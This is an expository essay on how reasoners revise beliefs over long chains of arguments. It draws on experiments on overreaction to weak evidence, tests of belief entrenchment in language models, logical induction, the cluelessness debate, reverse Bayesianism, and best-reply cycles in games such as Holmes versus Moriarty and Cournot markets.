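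Over a long series of signals, forgetting part of one's previous opinion can cause more excess movement than overreacting to new signals. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who received 20 signals, each pointing to the truth 75% of the time, and then learned the answer. When people gave each new signal 1.25 times its proper weight, their opinions moved 27% too much. When they gave their previous opinion only 0.75 of its proper weight at every step, their opinions moved 144% too much. Even a weight of 0.95 led to 14% too much movement.

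A person could plausibly climb a ladder badly by hearing an argument for the action, then one against it, and nearly starting again from the latest one each time. Their accuracy may not reveal the problem. If someone remembers only the latest signal, and that signal is right 75% of the time, they will say "75%" and be right 75% of the time. They are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often they are right, but they will keep changing their mind forever.

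Excess movement also measures how far confidence tends to fall back towards 50%. If a person's later answers average 60% whenever they first say 70%, they should say 60% to begin with. One ladder is rarely enough to show this. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a minimum amount of data for a more sensitive test that pools many records. It works out at about a dozen questions that start at 50% and later get an answer. Few people have answers to a dozen questions about the long-term future, so most would have to test themselves on more ordinary questions and hope that their habits are the same.

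### Weak arguments and strong ones

Most experiments on how people revise their beliefs have found that people react too little to evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, suspect that this is because the experiments used strong evidence. They point to a survey of 21 papers on such experiments, none of which used a signal that was right less than 60% of the time.

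In one experiment, 500 people saw signals of 16 different strengths. Each person started with two equally likely possibilities, saw one signal pointing to one of them, and stated a new probability. A signal that is right 55% of the time should raise the probability from 50% to 55%. People overreacted to signals that were right less than about 64% of the time and underreacted to stronger ones. They treated the weakest signals as twice as strong as they were.

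The researchers fitted a curve to the answers: perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76, where strength is the natural logarithm of the odds. On this curve, people treat a signal that is right 51% of the time as if it were right 52% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time as if it were right 83%.

For someone near 50%, treating a weak argument as twice as strong as it is doubles the change in probability and so quadruples the squared change. A long series of weak arguments on both sides could therefore make a person's confidence swing much more than it should, even if the exaggerations cancel out. A single strong argument that ought to end the discussion would count for too little. Participants who could buy signals also bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

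The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Augenblick and colleagues studied more than 20,000 sporting events and options on the S&P 500 stock index. They used the time left until the result as a rough guide to how informative the news was. Option prices moved too much when the result was months away, but by the right amount or too little in the last two weeks.

This makes overreaction likely on long ladders about the distant future, where almost every argument is weak. But the people in the experiment knew exactly how reliable each signal was. Someone who hears a new argument about nanotechnology also has to guess how reliable it is, and nobody has measured whether people guess too high or too low.

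### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun running the same tests on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can make a model reason about hundreds of questions and read every step.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) examined how six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned about three kinds of questions: forecasts of real events, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Another model read each step and estimated, from 0 to 1, how strongly the model that wrote it believed the claim.

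The Martingale Score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in belief from the prior belief. A coherent reasoner's slope is zero, since nobody should be able to predict which way a coherent reasoner's belief will move. A positive slope means entrenchment, in which high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall. If the probabilities for two questions start at 30% and 70% and the score is 0.1, one step of reasoning widens the gap between them by an average of four percentage points.

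When the models reasoned step by step on their own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for scientific papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072. In forecasting, setups with more entrenchment were less accurate.

These models had the opposite problem to someone who keeps reversing a verdict. When they reasoned alone, they mostly found reasons for what they already believed. The results were less consistent when He et al. had copies of a model debate each other. For forecasts, most of the debate scores were slightly negative, and none was clearly different from zero.

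Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found overreaction instead. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven search problems, such as finding the combination of ingredients and temperature that makes a chemical reaction work best. In each of ten rounds, the model chose a batch of experiments, then saw the results.

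The researchers used another model to estimate, from the reasoning, how likely the tested model thought each option was to belong to the best combination. They could do this for six of the seven problems. Beliefs moved too much at every step they measured, and the first change was roughly three times as large as the average later one. Results differed little whether a model saw the real names of the chemicals, generic labels, or a disguised version in which it chose among things like cars and birds. Estimating beliefs from the experiments a model chose, instead of from its reasoning, gave the same result.

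Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in how people use these tests. If a model's true belief stays at 50% but random error raises one estimate to 60%, the next estimate will probably be lower, so the model will seem to have overreacted and then changed its mind. In a simulation, a perfectly coherent agent had a Martingale Score of −0.035 when the researchers measured its beliefs with this kind of noise, and 0.002 after they corrected for it.

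The five models still overreacted after the correction. The flaw also affects the earlier study, which did not correct for it. Independent errors lower the score, and He and colleagues found positive scores, so the true entrenchment may have been stronger than they reported. Errors that are not independent could raise the score, for example if the model that estimated the beliefs mistook a long argument for a confident one.

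The two results are fairly consistent. In the first study, the models mostly had no new input besides their own reasoning, and they drifted further towards their first opinion. In the second, they received new data in every round and relied on it too much. Whether a language model climbs a deliberation ladder or stays with its first verdict may therefore depend on whether someone else supplies the objections. Neither study tested this directly, and much stronger models have appeared since.

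In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Each model received no new information but could see its own earlier answers. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they did not need another model to estimate it.

The model received no new information about the question, so its average probabilities should have stayed the same. In a detailed test of Llama on a common-sense question, the probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five answers it had given independently beforehand greatly reduced the drift, as did extra training that rewarded the model when its early answers agreed with later ones.

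Settling did not make the probabilities trustworthy. On a set of common-sense questions, showing Llama five earlier answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 78%, no better than when it answered once. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 13 to 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues conclude that coherence is necessary for good probabilities but does not guarantee them. Similarly, a person who goes over the same question every night and always reaches the same verdict may still have misplaced confidence in it.

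### New arguments are not new observations

A serious objection to applying the theorems to ladders is that they describe someone who learns new facts about the world, whereas someone on a ladder is often working out what follows from facts they already knew. In the hardware ladder, the measurements of how AI abilities grew with computing power were new observations, but the point that unused chips pile up when software is the bottleneck was an inference from what people already knew. Almost all of the nanotechnology ladder consists of arguments that a person could have thought of without new observations.

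Probability theory cannot represent this kind of discovery, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from their beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π as an example. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. A real person who has not done the calculation should be about 10% sure that the digit is a 7, and should change their mind after doing it, even though they have observed nothing new.

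So a person who swings 13 times between 30% and 70% while working through arguments has not necessarily broken any rule of probability. The limit on swings can still apply if they try to predict the outcome of a week's thinking, as the foundation in the earlier example did with its safety review. But they must then assign probabilities to where the thinking might lead, which is hard for arguments they have not yet thought of.

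Garrabrant and colleagues looked for a standard that a reasoner with limited time could meet. They imagine a market in which people trade shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the share's price, and the reasoner must buy or sell at that price on any day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves one theorem after another.

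A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard and prove that its probability for every statement eventually settles.

In outline, the proof supposes that the price of a statement keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could then buy a share each time the price was below 40 and sell it each time the price was above 60, making at least 20 cents on every round trip. The profits would grow without limit, which the standard forbids, so the price must stop swinging. The trader never needs to find out whether the statement is true, because the money comes entirely from the reasoner's changes of mind. This makes the argument attractive for ladders about the far future, where we may never learn the answer.

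Logical induction also has other features of good reasoning. In the limit, its probabilities are fully consistent with each other. The reasoner learns to recognise patterns long before it can prove the individual cases. For example, if a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, a logical inductor that has seen enough outputs becomes confident that the next one will be 0, 1 or 2 before the program finishes. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

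But logical induction does not recover the limits on the number of swings. A trader's profits from a million swings would still be finite, so a logical inductor could change its mind a million times before it settled. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor limits on how long that takes, and that the algorithm is impractical. Logical induction also gives no method for choosing what to think about next, which is a large part of the problem on a ladder. Finally, it deals with statements in a formal language, and nobody can write "funding this technology does more good than harm" as a formal statement.

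The trader is still a useful test for someone who is thinking rather than observing. Suppose a share pays $1 if an action does more good than harm, and a person's probability that it does first reaches 70%, then swings 13 times between 70% and 30%. A friend who knew nothing about the subject could have made 40 cents six times by buying the share from them at 30 cents and selling it back at 70 cents. If the person expects the friend could keep doing this, their next answer should be closer to 50%.

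## Considerations nobody has thought of yet

A person can check how they have handled the arguments they know, but arguments they haven't encountered may matter more. The random-walk models assume that unseen considerations are equally likely to support or oppose an action, which lets a person act on the running total of the considerations seen so far. If that assumption is wrong, the total may be a poor guide to whether the action is good.

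### When unseen effects cancel

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays many other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

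The number of people affected grows with each generation, so these effects don't fade. As in the random-walk models, they are very unlikely to cancel out in fact. The difference between two children's lives will almost certainly outweigh the benefit of help with one crossing. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping will turn out better than walking on.

The expected effects can still cancel. Helping might lead to the birth of a saint and walking on to the birth of a tyrant, or the other way round, and nothing the person knows favours either possibility. If they give both the same probability, only the benefit to the old lady is left to compare. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

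Her argument relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. The principle can give contradictory answers depending on how you divide the possibilities. If you know only that a book's cover has a single colour, you could divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red" and give red a probability of 50%, or divide them into ten colours and give red 10%. But the two versions of the old lady's story differ only in which action leads to which child, so there is an obvious way to divide them.

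Complex cluelessness arises when a person has reasons on both sides that are not symmetrical. Lewis gives the example of donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Saving children's lives may make the future population larger or smaller, and a larger population may be good or bad for economic growth, science and social stability. People have evidence and arguments on both sides of these questions, and no reason to think the two sides balance exactly. Greaves therefore accepts that the principle of indifference cannot help here.

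*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. The distinction is certainly hard to draw, because helping the old lady may also keep her alive a little longer, which has more predictable effects on her family and on public spending.

Considerations that nobody has thought of seem at first to be the simple kind, because it is hard to have evidence about an argument you have never imagined. Nate Soares treats "black swans", or events nobody foresees, this way. If he has no reason to think they will make something more or less likely, he leaves his probability unchanged but expects it to move more in future.

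### How one discovery changes the rest

DiGiovanni (2026) objects that this symmetry breaks as soon as somebody discovers a new consideration, because that consideration is also evidence about the ones still missing. His summary of the argument, *Cluelessness*, shares its title with Greaves's paper.

Suppose that a project has a direct benefit of 2 and six remote effects, each worth either +1 or −1. The person discovers one remote effect, and it is bad, so the running total is +1. What they should expect of the other five depends on what they assumed at the start:

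| Assumption about the six remote effects | Expected sum of the other five | Estimate for the project |
|---|---|---|
| Each is an independent coin toss | 0 | +1 |
| Any share of good effects, from none to all, was equally likely | −1.67 | −0.67 |
| Exactly three are good and three are bad | +1 | +2 |

Before the discovery, all three assumptions were symmetrical and gave the remote effects an expected value of zero. Afterwards, they led to different conclusions about whether the project was worth doing.

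In the discussion of DiGiovanni's summary, Robi Rahman said that discovering which way an estimate is biased is great news, because people can then correct the estimate and act on it. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions and that the overall correction is unclear.

Rahman is right that a broken symmetry is no problem by itself. Coherent reasoners expect discoveries to move their estimates, and anyone who can justify one row of the table has a definite answer. So DiGiovanni has to show not only that cancelling fails, but also that people have no good reason to choose one row or any particular mixture of the three. The choice is made harder by the way people search, since they may have found the bad effect first only because they were looking for objections.

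### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni's argument is about impartial altruism, which counts everyone an action affects, wherever and whenever they live. His 2026 version has three premises.

Under the normative premise, a person is justified in preferring action A to action B on impartial grounds only if they in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. A rule of thumb that favours A can justify the preference only if they have reason to think it tracks those consequences.

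According to the conceptual premise, a person whose understanding of the consequences is coarse enough has no grounds for expecting their idealised self to rank A above, below or equal to B. They should not make up a precise expected value for each action or force themselves to give a "best guess" about which value is higher.

The empirical premise is that our understanding is this coarse for every pair of actions. Nobody has seen a civilisation after superintelligence or space colonisation. A category such as "misaligned AI takes over" covers futures of very different value, and dividing it into smaller categories still leaves each one vague. DiGiovanni also appeals to his pessimistic induction from past discoveries that reversed a verdict.

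He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. People can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

DiGiovanni represents this kind of ignorance with an imprecise expected value, which is the set of expected values a person gets from all the reasonable ways of filling in what they don't know. This set is usually an interval. If the person in the example cannot justify any weighting of the three rows, their interval runs from −0.67 to +2. DiGiovanni means that the person's evidence does not determine a single figure, not that the interval contains a true figure that more thought would reveal.

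On his view, one action is better than another only if it has higher expected value under every reasonable assumption, a condition known as the maximality rule. The project is better than doing nothing under two of the assumptions and worse under the third. The two options are therefore incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

A small improvement shows the difference between incomparability and indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two holidays will choose the first if it becomes a dollar cheaper. But if the project's direct benefit rises by 0.1, its interval becomes −0.57 to +2.1, which still spans zero, so the person still cannot rank it against doing nothing. The benefit would have to rise by more than 0.67 for the project to rank above doing nothing.

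Two actions can be comparable even when their intervals overlap. If a second project were identical to the first except for an extra benefit of 0.1, it would be better under every assumption, although the two intervals would overlap almost completely.

Someone with a wide interval stops reversing their verdict on a deliberation ladder only because they no longer reach one. If their interval runs from −100 to +100, a consideration worth −5 moves it to −105 to +95, and they remain undecided.

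### Is unawareness worse than uncertainty?

Greaves and MacAskill argue that unawareness threatens precise expected values no more than ordinary uncertainty does, because in both cases people lack information about what might happen but can still weigh the possibilities against each other. DiGiovanni answers that an uncertain person can say exactly what the possible outcomes are, while someone unaware of them can't and so has nothing definite to weigh.

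This contrast is too sharp for most real decisions. "It will rain tomorrow" also covers an enormous number of different days, yet people sensibly decide whether to take an umbrella. Another critic, Ngo, similarly argues that people never have complete models of everyday problems and are presumably not clueless about them. DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree. He puts the threshold where a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and thinks the impartial good is well past it. This is reasonable, but his conclusion depends on which choices count as arbitrary, and people can disagree about that.

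Lewis replies with evidence from forecasting. In December 2017 a website asked whether any EU country besides the United Kingdom would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about politics in the other 27 countries and estimated 10% without looking anything up. No country scheduled one. Someone who considered every probability from 5% to 60% reasonable could not have decided whether to bet against a referendum at even odds, and would have missed an easy profit.

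One success proves little, but Lewis has a longer record. His average Brier score, a measure of squared forecasting error where lower is better, is about 0.23. The median forecaster on the same questions scored about 0.32, and always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.5. He argues that hasty guesses about the long-term future should also be better than nothing, because forecasters, like people making those guesses, rely on long chains of doubtful inferences and may be missing something important.

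DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence. But he points out that nobody has tested whether intuitions about total consequences are usually right, and that the things that determine those consequences may be unlike the ones forecasters know. Lewis's record is good evidence that a precise guess can be useful even when it feels arbitrary. It is much weaker evidence that people can guess whether economic growth will be good for the next million years, because forecasters have never had answers to questions like that to learn from.

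Lewis's other objection is that intervals can stay wide despite strong evidence. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias and allow every probability of heads between 0 and 100%. You then toss it 1,000 times, and it lands heads every time. One of the opinions you allowed at the start was as firm as if you had already seen a million tails, and it still gives heads a probability of about 0.1%. Other opinions were firmer still, so the interval hardly narrows. Similarly, several studies might find that bednets increase population without much changing the firmest opinion in a person's set.

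One answer is to exclude such stubborn opinions. If you allow only starting opinions that carry as much weight as ten earlier tosses, 1,000 heads narrow the interval to between 99% and 100%. So imprecise beliefs can converge, given enough evidence and a limit on how stubborn the starting opinions may be. But choosing that limit takes the kind of judgement that imprecise probabilities were meant to avoid, and we may never get that much evidence about the far future.

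Another worry is that people with incomparable options will accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Someone might own A+, a slightly improved version of A, and find both incomparable with B. They may then swap A+ for B, and B for A. DiGiovanni replies that this shows incomparability to be irrational only if people must ignore their past choices. Someone who remembers giving up A+ can refuse the second swap.

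### The 2026 critiques

In summer 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. Aldred (2026) reports in *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition* that the 76 essays submitted did not significantly change the judges' minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict is only modest evidence that the critiques failed.

The winning essay accepts imprecise expected values and argues that they justify some preferences after all. Suppose there are two reasonable assumptions, and three actions have these expected values:

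| Action | First assumption | Second assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −10 |
| B | −10 | +10 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 0 | 0 |

C is incomparable with both A and B, because each of them beats C under one assumption and loses to it under the other. But tossing a coin between A and B is better than C under both assumptions. This rules out C, though it gives no reason to choose A over B. The example is a good objection to the claim that no preference is ever justified, provided that people can identify actions like C in practice. One judge doubted that they can, and also pointed out that an action can be best under one assumption and terrible under another.

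Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected to the maximality rule because one dissenting assumption out of thousands is enough to make two actions incomparable, and a tiny piece of evidence that removes it produces a clear preference. Vinding would let preferences come in degrees. One of his measures divides the distance between the midpoints of two intervals by the sum of their half-widths. For the project with an interval from −0.67 to +2, compared with doing nothing, this gives 0.67 ÷ 1.33, or 0.5 in the project's favour.

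Vinding's complaint about the sudden jump is persuasive, but his measure depends heavily on the interval's endpoints. If the lower endpoint were −3 instead of −0.67, the score would be −0.2. A judge objected that these endpoints are hopelessly fuzzy, so people may be unable to say even which action is better to some degree.

### Could even learning be unjustified?

If no action is better than any other on impartial grounds, finding out more is no better than acting at random. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a post from August 2026, treats this as a reason to doubt that people are completely clueless. It seems strange that they couldn't justify even the steps that would make them less clueless.

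Imprecise probabilities have an odd feature called dilation, in which new information makes an interval wider. Suppose a $40 ticket pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, for an expected profit of $10. You have no idea whether economic growth is good in the long run, so you allow any probability from 0 to 100%. Someone who knows both answers offers to tell you whether they "match", meaning that either the coin landed heads and growth is good, or it landed tails and growth is bad.

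If they match, you should be exactly as confident of heads as you are that growth is good, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The ticket's expected profit now ranges from −$40 to +$60. The range is the same if they don't match. Either way, free information turns a good bet into one you cannot assess, so you might even pay not to hear it. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under broad conditions, free information cannot lower a rational person's expected value when probabilities are precise. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists imprecise probabilities among the known exceptions.

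DiGiovanni doubts the value of learning because it has side effects. Someone who spends an evening studying whether a project is robust may later attempt something worse than they otherwise would have.

He needs these side effects, or something like them, because if you could learn a project's true value for free and fund it only if it was good, you would do at least as well as if you funded it blindly or did nothing, whatever you assumed. Real research is slower and less conclusive, but it is still hard to believe that the effects of an evening's reading are as difficult to judge as those of an AI policy. This is probably the argument's least plausible consequence, and it gives some reason to reject the claim about every pair of actions while accepting a weaker claim about large interventions.

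### Making room for new possibilities

Standard probability theory has a rule for revising the probabilities of possibilities people already have in mind, but no rule for adding a new possibility. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed such a rule in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities keep the same probabilities relative to each other.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson discuss a conservationist who is considering releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus. (Australia did this in the 1920s, and it worked, but some other imported pest controls ended badly.) Suppose she sees a 75% chance that the moth will wipe out the cactus, worth +10, and a 25% chance that it will die out and waste her money, worth −2. The expected value of releasing it is +7. Then she realises that the moth might survive by eating native plants, which would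 be worth −50.

Reverse Bayesianism requires her to keep the first two probabilities in a ratio of three to one, but it doesn't determine how much probability to move from them to the new possibility. If she gives the new possibility 10%, the expected value falls to +1.3, and if she gives it 20%, it falls to −4.4. The verdict reverses at about 12%, and the rule doesn't determine whether she should be above or below that.

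Even the ratio may need to change. If she thought of the danger because imported insects had become pests elsewhere, she has also learned that such insects survive well in new places, so she should be less worried that the moth will die out. Steele and Stefánsson give counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism and propose a different principle, awareness reflection, under which a person's current probability should equal the average probability they expect to have after becoming aware of more possibilities.

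This extends the martingale rule to new ideas. Anyone who followed the principle at every step would have to expect their probability for a claim they can already state to settle eventually. But the principle covers only growth in awareness that people anticipate. Steele and Stefánsson accept that unexpected growth can change beliefs radically and unpredictably, so a person who expects their probability to settle may be wrong.

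*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models someone who acts on a theory of what causes what and revises it when the results don't fit. In one example, a governor in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras. Local people began breeding cobras, some of the snakes escaped, and the number of cobras rose. The governor had to adopt a theory that included the breeding, and under that theory the best policy was to end the bounty.

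If chance plays no part in the results, the person in the model eventually settles on one action, because there are finitely many theories, each change of mind rules out at least one, and the true theory is among those the person can fall back on. But the person may still be wrong after settling. For example, a tribe that prays every morning to make the sun rise will never see evidence against its theory unless it skips a day.

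When chance does play a part, the person may keep switching forever. Suppose two levers each pay out 50% of the time, but the person believes that one pays out 75% of the time and the other 50%, and doesn't know which is which. Whichever lever they pull, they gradually come to believe it is the worse one and switch to the other, where the same thing happens. They never settle because they don't consider the possibility that both levers pay out 50% of the time. In this case they lose nothing by switching, since the levers are equally good.

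Halpern and colleagues also describe a person who knows that their theories may be incomplete. This person cannot say what they are missing, but gives each action a probability, ξ, of producing something they cannot explain, and gives such a surprise a value, v*. The value of an action is then

ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × value according to the theories they know

Suppose an action is worth +10 according to the known theories and has a 20% chance of producing a surprise. If v* is zero, the action is worth +8, and if v* is −50, it is worth −2. The formula lets people include the unknown in a decision without describing it, but they still have to guess v*. Someone who could not justify any figure between −50 and +50 could only place the action's value in an interval from −2 to +18, and DiGiovanni's problem would return. Halpern and colleagues define a steady state for this person too, in which the person's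 beliefs and estimates of the chance of surprise both stop changing, but they do not prove that the person ever reaches it.

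## Reasoning about how rivals will respond

A new rung can be somebody's reply to the last verdict rather than a discovery about the world. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem", Sherlock Holmes is on a train to Dover, from where he can escape to the Continent, when he sees his enemy Professor Moriarty on the platform. Moriarty can hire a special train and overtake him. Holmes can stay on until Dover or get off at Canterbury, the only stop on the way, and Moriarty has the same choice. If they get off at the same place, Moriarty will kill Holmes.

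Holmes is fleeing Moriarty by train. He should go to Dover, because he can escape from there. But Moriarty will expect that and go to Dover too, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. Moriarty will also expect that, so Holmes should stay on to Dover. Holmes can keep reversing his decision this way forever, even though neither man learns anything new about the trains.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved the problem in the book that founded game theory. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, gives the values they chose for Moriarty, who wants a high number while Holmes wants a low one:

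| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes stops at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Suppose Holmes goes to Dover with probability p. Moriarty then averages 100p if he goes to Dover and 100 − 150p if he stops at Canterbury. When p is 0.4, Moriarty averages 40 either way, so Holmes should stop at Canterbury with probability 0.6. By the same reasoning, Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 0.6. Moriarty then catches Holmes 48% of the time. Holmes reaches the Continent 16% of the time, and 36% of the time he gets away at Canterbury but remains in England.

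The reasoning settles on a random mix of the two options. Moriarty gains nothing even if he knows the exact odds Holmes is using. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* compares this with both men tossing fair coins, which would give Holmes a 50% chance of survival instead of 52%. More importantly, Moriarty could exploit Holmes's fair coin by always going to Dover, which would raise his average payoff from 40 to 50.

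Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that Holmes was "as good as 48% dead" when his train left London. Carter objects that 48% is only a probability and Holmes will end up either alive or dead, so he should insist on playing the game out. The solution also requires Holmes to hide the result of his random choice until it is too late for Moriarty to react, and a government that debates its budget in public can't hide its choice that way.

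### How strong is the reply?

Rivals often offset only part of what somebody does. Suppose an action has an effect of 1, a rival's reply offsets a fraction b of it, the reply to that offsets a fraction b of the rival's move, and so on. The net effect is

1 − b + b² − b³ + …

| b | Net effect after each move | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, 0.69, … | Settles at 0.67 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … | Alternates forever |
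| 1.5 | 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63, 3.44, … | Swings ever wider |

When b is below 1, the net effect settles at 1/(1 + b) and never falls below zero, so the verdict doesn't flip. When b is above 1, every reply flips it. In the random-walk models the direction of the next step was unknown, but here b determines all the later rungs, so estimating b is more useful than listing more replies.

People predicting a rival's response also need to know how many replies will happen. Suppose an action has a direct effect of 1, and b, the strength of the rival's reply, is 1.5. If the rival replies once and nobody does anything further, the net effect is −0.5. If both sides look ahead and choose moves that fit each other, the rival offsets 1.5 times the remaining net effect, x, so x = 1 − 1.5x, and x is 0.4. People can therefore agree about the strength of the reply and still disagree about whether the action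 is good, because one imagines a single reply and another imagines both sides planning ahead. The ever wider swings occur only if both sides keep reacting to the last move without looking ahead.

### Two firms settle, four do not

Economists have studied this in a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Firms that sell the same product each decide how much to make, and the price falls as total output rises. In the simplest version, a firm's best reply to one extra unit from its rivals is to make half a unit less. If all n firms make one unit more, each faces n − 1 extra units from the others and cuts back by (n − 1)/2. So b is 0.5 with two firms, 1 with three and 1.5 with four.

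Theocharis (1960) is known for showing what follows when all the firms adjust at once. Puu (2006), in *Rational Expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis Problem*, points out that the Swedish economist Tord Palander had already stated the result in 1939. Say that the price is 100 minus total output, each unit costs 1 to make, and every firm starts by making 30 units:

| Firms | Output of each firm, round by round | What happens |
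|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30, 34.5, 32.3, 33.4, … | Settles at 33 |
| 3 | 30, 19.5, 30, 19.5, … | Cycles |
| 4 | 30, 4.5, 42.8, 0, 49.5, 0, 49.5, … | Swings wider until output reaches zero |

With four firms, the swings in output stop growing only because no firm can produce less than zero. After that, all the firms produce far too much in one round and nothing in the next.

The firms could notice this pattern and plan for it, but Puu shows that doing so lengthens the cycle. If they all learn that conditions repeat every two rounds, and respond to what happened two rounds ago, the cycle becomes four rounds long. If they all learn the four-round cycle, it becomes eight rounds long. The only pattern they can all learn without changing it is one in which every firm's output stays constant.

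Real people are steadier than the theory predicts. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, put 48 people into markets of four firms for 40 rounds and gave them a calculator that worked out their best reply. In half of the markets, everyone could change their output in every round, so the theory predicted wild swings. Total output in these markets averaged 82.8 over the last 35 rounds, close to the stable level of 79.2, and varied less in the second half of the experiment than the first.

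The participants avoided the swings because they made the full best reply only about 5% of the time. Usually they moved part of the way towards it, and they also tended to copy the average output of the other firms. If four firms all move only halfway to their best replies, each round removes three-quarters of the distance to the stable level.

This caution is common but not universal. Huck and colleagues mention an experiment by Cox and Walker (1998) on two-firm markets. In the markets that the researchers had designed to be unstable, people almost never came near the stable level.

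### How common are cycles?

Moriarty and the four firms might be unusual cases. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2017) estimates how often replies cycle in two-player games with random payoffs. The players take turns, each making the best reply to the other's last move, until they either reach a pair of moves that neither wants to change or enter a cycle.

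When each player has 30 possible moves and one player's payoffs are unrelated to the other's, 84% of games contain at least one cycle, and 36% have no stable pair of moves. Cycles are more common when what is good for one player tends to be bad for the other. With ten moves each and a correlation of −0.7 between the payoffs, 97.3% of games contain at least one cycle.

Cycles are much rarer in simple games. When each player has two moves and the payoffs are unrelated, the same counting method finds a cycle in only one game out of eight. Reducing a policy to "fund" or "don't fund" therefore hides some possible cycles, although it helped to produce reversals on the nanotechnology ladder.

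Making the best reply to the last move is a crude way to play, so Pangallo and colleagues also simulated six learning methods that are more realistic, including one in which players try to anticipate their opponent's next move. The share of cycles in a game predicted fairly well how often each method failed to settle. But real conflicts are not random. People design markets, treaties and elections partly to make them stable, and nobody has counted how many real games contain cycles. The result is a good reason not to assume that rivals will settle into a stable pattern, but it is weak evidence about any particular rivalry.

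### How many steps do people take?

A person who reasons about rivals also has to guess how far ahead the rivals are thinking. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, measured this by asking groups of 15 to 18 people to choose a number from 0 to 100. The person closest to two-thirds of the average won about $13.

If everyone else chooses at random, the average will be 50, so the best choice is about 33. If everyone else works that out, the best choice is about 22, then 15, then 10, and so on down to zero. The reasoning never reverses direction, which makes it easy to see where people stop.

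The average choice was 36.7, and nobody chose zero. Almost half the participants chose numbers close to the first or second step, and only 6–10% went to the third step or beyond. Choices fell when the same groups played again, but participants were mostly starting from the previous average rather than thinking further ahead. The most common depth was two steps in all four rounds.

Thinking further ahead than everyone else doesn't help. In another version of the game, the target was half the average, and the best choice turned out to be about 13.5. Someone who stopped after two steps of reasoning would have chosen 12.5, much closer to the target than someone who reasoned all the way to zero.

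In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) model people as taking different numbers of steps of reasoning. People who take no steps choose at random, and everyone else assumes that all the others take fewer steps than they do. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of 1.5 steps fits the results of many different games. At that average, about 22% of people take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 19% take three or more.

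One of their games produces a real deliberation ladder. People decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for, say, only 60% of them. If the others choose at random, half will enter, so you should enter. But if everybody works that out, they will all enter, so you should stay out. If everybody works *that* out, the market will be empty, so you should enter. The verdict flips at every step for anyone who assumes that all the others are exactly one step behind.

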